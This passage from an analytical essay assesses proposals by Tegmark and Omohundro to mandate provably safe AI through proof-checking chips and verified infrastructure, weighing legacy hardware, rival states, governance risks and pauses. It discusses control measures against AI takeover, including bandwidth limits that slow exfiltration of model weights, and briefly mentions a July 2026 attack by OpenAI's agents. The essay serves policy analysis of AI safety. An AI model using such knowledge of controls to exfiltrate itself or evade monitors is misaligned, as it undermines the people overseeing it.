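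A more familiar policy would make companies pay for the harm their systems cause. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that this will stop working, because lawsuits take years and victims have to know whose system harmed them. Someone can download an open model, alter it on a home computer and use it to attack anonymously. Omohundro suggests that online platforms, cloud providers and drone makers demand a signed record of each model's origin and changes. He would still rather prevent the harm than trace it afterwards.

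### Chips and models that people already have

A rule requiring proof checks on new chips would leave the old ones running. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, and all the new capacity has proof checks. After five years, the old chips would make up only 1/32 of the total, or about 3%. But an attacker needs a certain amount of computing, however small a share of the total that is. If developers also halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, the old chips could by then run 32 times as many copies of an equally capable model. Old chips eventually fail, and a government could buy back the largest collections, since big data centres are hard to hide.

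Another gap is that the mandate covers only powerful hardware. Omohundro points out that AI companies also make small models that run on phones, and that people have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times. As small models improve, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold until it included laptops, or leave increasingly capable systems outside the mandate.

By 2025 Omohundro had an answer that doesn't require checking every computation. Models mostly cause harm through their actions, so the checks can go on the machines and services that carry out those actions. This is a big retreat from GPUs that refuse all unproven code, but it makes some dangers much easier to cover. For example, there are far fewer DNA synthesisers than GPUs.

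Requiring proofs helps much less with hacking. An attack on a hospital arrives as network traffic, and the hospital's own computers have to withstand it. Protecting every possible victim would mean replacing nearly all the world's vulnerable software. Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro reasonably argue that verifying more of the world's infrastructure makes an AI takeover harder, even if some of it remains vulnerable. A verified power grid is worth having even if the hospitals it supplies are insecure. But partial coverage doesn't provide the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro promised.

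### Rival states

Omohundro considers a pause in AI development unstable because, if the United States stopped, China or another country could gain an advantage by speeding up. The same objection applies to the mandate. A country that ignored it would save the cost of the proofs and could deploy powerful systems that nobody knows how to prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard but don't explain how to get rivals to adopt it.

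Requiring proofs everywhere would be hard, but the concentrated supply of AI chips makes it easier. Most of the best AI chips come from one company's factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from one company in the Netherlands. A few governments could therefore impose proof checks on a large share of new chips. They would still need an agreement with China, which makes AI chips of its own.

Omohundro hopes that governments will eventually sign treaties that their hardware enforces. Such a treaty would be easier to trust than a promise if each side could confirm what was inside the other's chips. Currently, attestation can't confirm that, and inspectors can examine only samples.

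Omohundro argues in *Regulating AGI* that provable contracts can produce trusted results from untrusted AI in untrusted countries. For example, an electricity company could buy a control program from a foreign AI system and run its own check of the proof. This protects the company from a bad program, but it doesn't stop the foreign government from using the same AI system to attack the grid.

### Replacing machines and changing habits

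A software update can reach millions of computers in a day, but somebody has to make and install new hardware. If industrial controllers last 20 years and their owners replace them on the usual schedule, only a quarter will have proof checks after five years. Replacing them faster means scrapping equipment that still works.

In a 2024 online discussion, one participant thought the whole programme would need at least five to ten years of work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and so would mostly come too late. Omohundro replied that AI systems would do most of the work, and that people could start deciding now what they wanted built. The participant accepted this but was more worried about changing programmers' habits and upgrading physical infrastructure. Omohundro answered that programmers only have to realise that formal verification matters and get AI to do it, without learning it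 themselves.

That reply has held up fairly well for small programs, but it is weaker for physical equipment. Even if an AI system could design a verified controller in an afternoon, a technician would still have to install one at every substation.

Omohundro called human responses "the great unknown" and suspected that big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters. Goldhaber and Omohundro therefore proposed preparing detailed plans and small working examples, such as a provably secure camera system, for governments to adopt when the public demanded action.

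Preparing for that moment makes sense, since governments often tighten safety rules after accidents. But a disaster may not frighten people enough to pay for new infrastructure, or it may destroy their ability to build it. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a serious warning, and no government appears to have responded by requiring proofs. After a worse attack, the public might instead demand more surveillance or a ban on advanced AI.

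### Who controls the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro worry that giving small groups too much power makes them targets for attack. They don't want AI to have the power either. They propose secure hardware that allows each dangerous action only under precise conditions, so that no official can make an exception. But this transfers the power to whoever writes the conditions. Similarly, whoever issues the tokens that AI chips need could supply its allies and cut off everyone else, without hacking anything.

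They present automatic enforcement as an advantage because it doesn't rely on people fearing a court. But courts and officials also protect people from bad rules. Soldiers can refuse a monstrous order, and judges can overturn an unjust law. A government that controlled the top-level contracts would need far fewer people to cooperate, and its opponents' machines would stop working.

The two authors recognise some of this danger. They warn that companies increasingly capture the agencies meant to regulate them, list "provably compliant governance" as an unsolved problem, and call for enormous work on the social design of contracts. The Future of Life Institute's two-hour podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023) has a chapter called "Risks of totalitarianism" that lasts about two and a half minutes. The subject deserves far more attention, because a tyranny backed by unbreakable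 hardware might be permanent.

In 2024 Omohundro suggested formalising existing ways of making collective decisions, such as quadratic voting. Each voter has a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one question costs *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or one vote on each of 100 questions. A proof could show that the software counts these votes correctly. But a cheat who divided 100 credits among 100 false identities could cast 100 votes on one question instead of ten. The software would still count those votes correctly, so somebody has to decide separately who gets a vote.

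The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that proving a voting system correct is far less ambitious than keeping society safe from superhuman AI. Omohundro replied that this was only the first stage, because people can't rely on social contracts until they have secure hardware and correct software to run them. Omohundro describes one long-term future in which people have total freedom as long as they don't harm each other or the infrastructure, and in which it appears possible to set absolute limits on the world's computing. Somebody would have to define harm to the infrastructure, and the definition might cover a peaceful protest that blocked the road to a chip factory.

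Allison Duettmann discussed a less centralised approach on another Future of Life Institute podcast. Many actors would agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to develop, and cryptographic monitoring would let them enforce the agreement on each other. This would be a better defence against a single tyrant. But the members could still use their agreement to keep newcomers out, and people outside it would have no more say than before.

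### Whether the plan needs a pause

Nobody can yet prove much about the behaviour of the most capable AI models. If governments imposed the full mandate today, companies would have to stop running those models on powerful chips, except for any training the mandate exempted. The mandate would therefore begin as a pause, which would end for each system when somebody proved it safe.

Peter McCluskey reached a similar conclusion in the 2023 LessWrong review, but imagined insurance companies as the enforcers. If the law made developers pay for any harm and required them to carry insurance, insurers might demand proofs of safety for advanced GPUs. McCluskey guessed that this would pause AI progress for roughly one to ten years, but didn't know whether the pause would end because the proofs succeeded or because enforcement failed. McCluskey gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing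 AI risk if the world coordinated to require it, but found such coordination hard to imagine.

Omohundro signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and later said that the letter had started a good discussion but had probably not slowed anyone down. Omohundro thinks a pause gains only a little time, which people should use to develop provable safety. One reader replied that even an unstable pause helps, because if the United States alone stopped, fewer people would be working on dangerous AI.

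The plan is an alternative to a pause only if people can build enough of the verified infrastructure before dangerous AI arrives. That looks unlikely for hardware. Using AI saves time, but an AI system that can redesign the world's chips and software can probably also attack the old ones, which will still be in use. A pause might therefore be most useful once AI has that ability. Companies would stop training stronger models while existing ones, under tight containment, kept writing code and proofs.

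### Proof in the agendas of 2025 and 2026

Official and research agendas give formal verification a much smaller role. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Tegmark helped plan it and coordinate the writing. The document follows the principle of defence in depth, which means using several kinds of protection in case one fails. Guaranteed safety by design is one of six topics under building AI systems, and the document has separate sections on testing, interpretability and monitoring.

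Song and colleagues write that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but that current methods can't provide strong assurance about the most advanced systems. They suggest guaranteeing only some parts of a system, which leaves less for people to control by other means. Their document excludes policy research, so they take no position on requiring proofs. They include research on hardware that shows who is running what, where and how much, but this hardware would report on programs without requiring them to carry proofs.

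The British research agency ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, explains that timely international agreement now looks less likely, so ARIA's programme now focuses on making society more resilient. The programme has also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to verification tools because AI has advanced faster than expected.

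In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues report that formal verification ranked ninth for importance but missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that reflects how hard the work is and how much others are already doing. They treat it as one of four complementary approaches to controlling AI agents, alongside permission systems, risk management and threat modelling. They also warn that verification must not be so restrictive that it prevents productive use of AI. The 2023 mandate would prevent productive use of any system that nobody could prove safe.

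Tegmark and Omohundro could fairly object that a clever attacker will look for a path through the holes in every layer. That makes a proved layer valuable, because an attacker can't get past it without breaking one of its assumptions. Gekker and colleagues suggest, for example, verified network equipment that limits how much data an AI agent can upload. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, an agent would need 1,000 days to upload them, which would give the people monitoring it plenty of time to notice. A stolen password is small enough to fit within the limit, so other layers would have to stop that.
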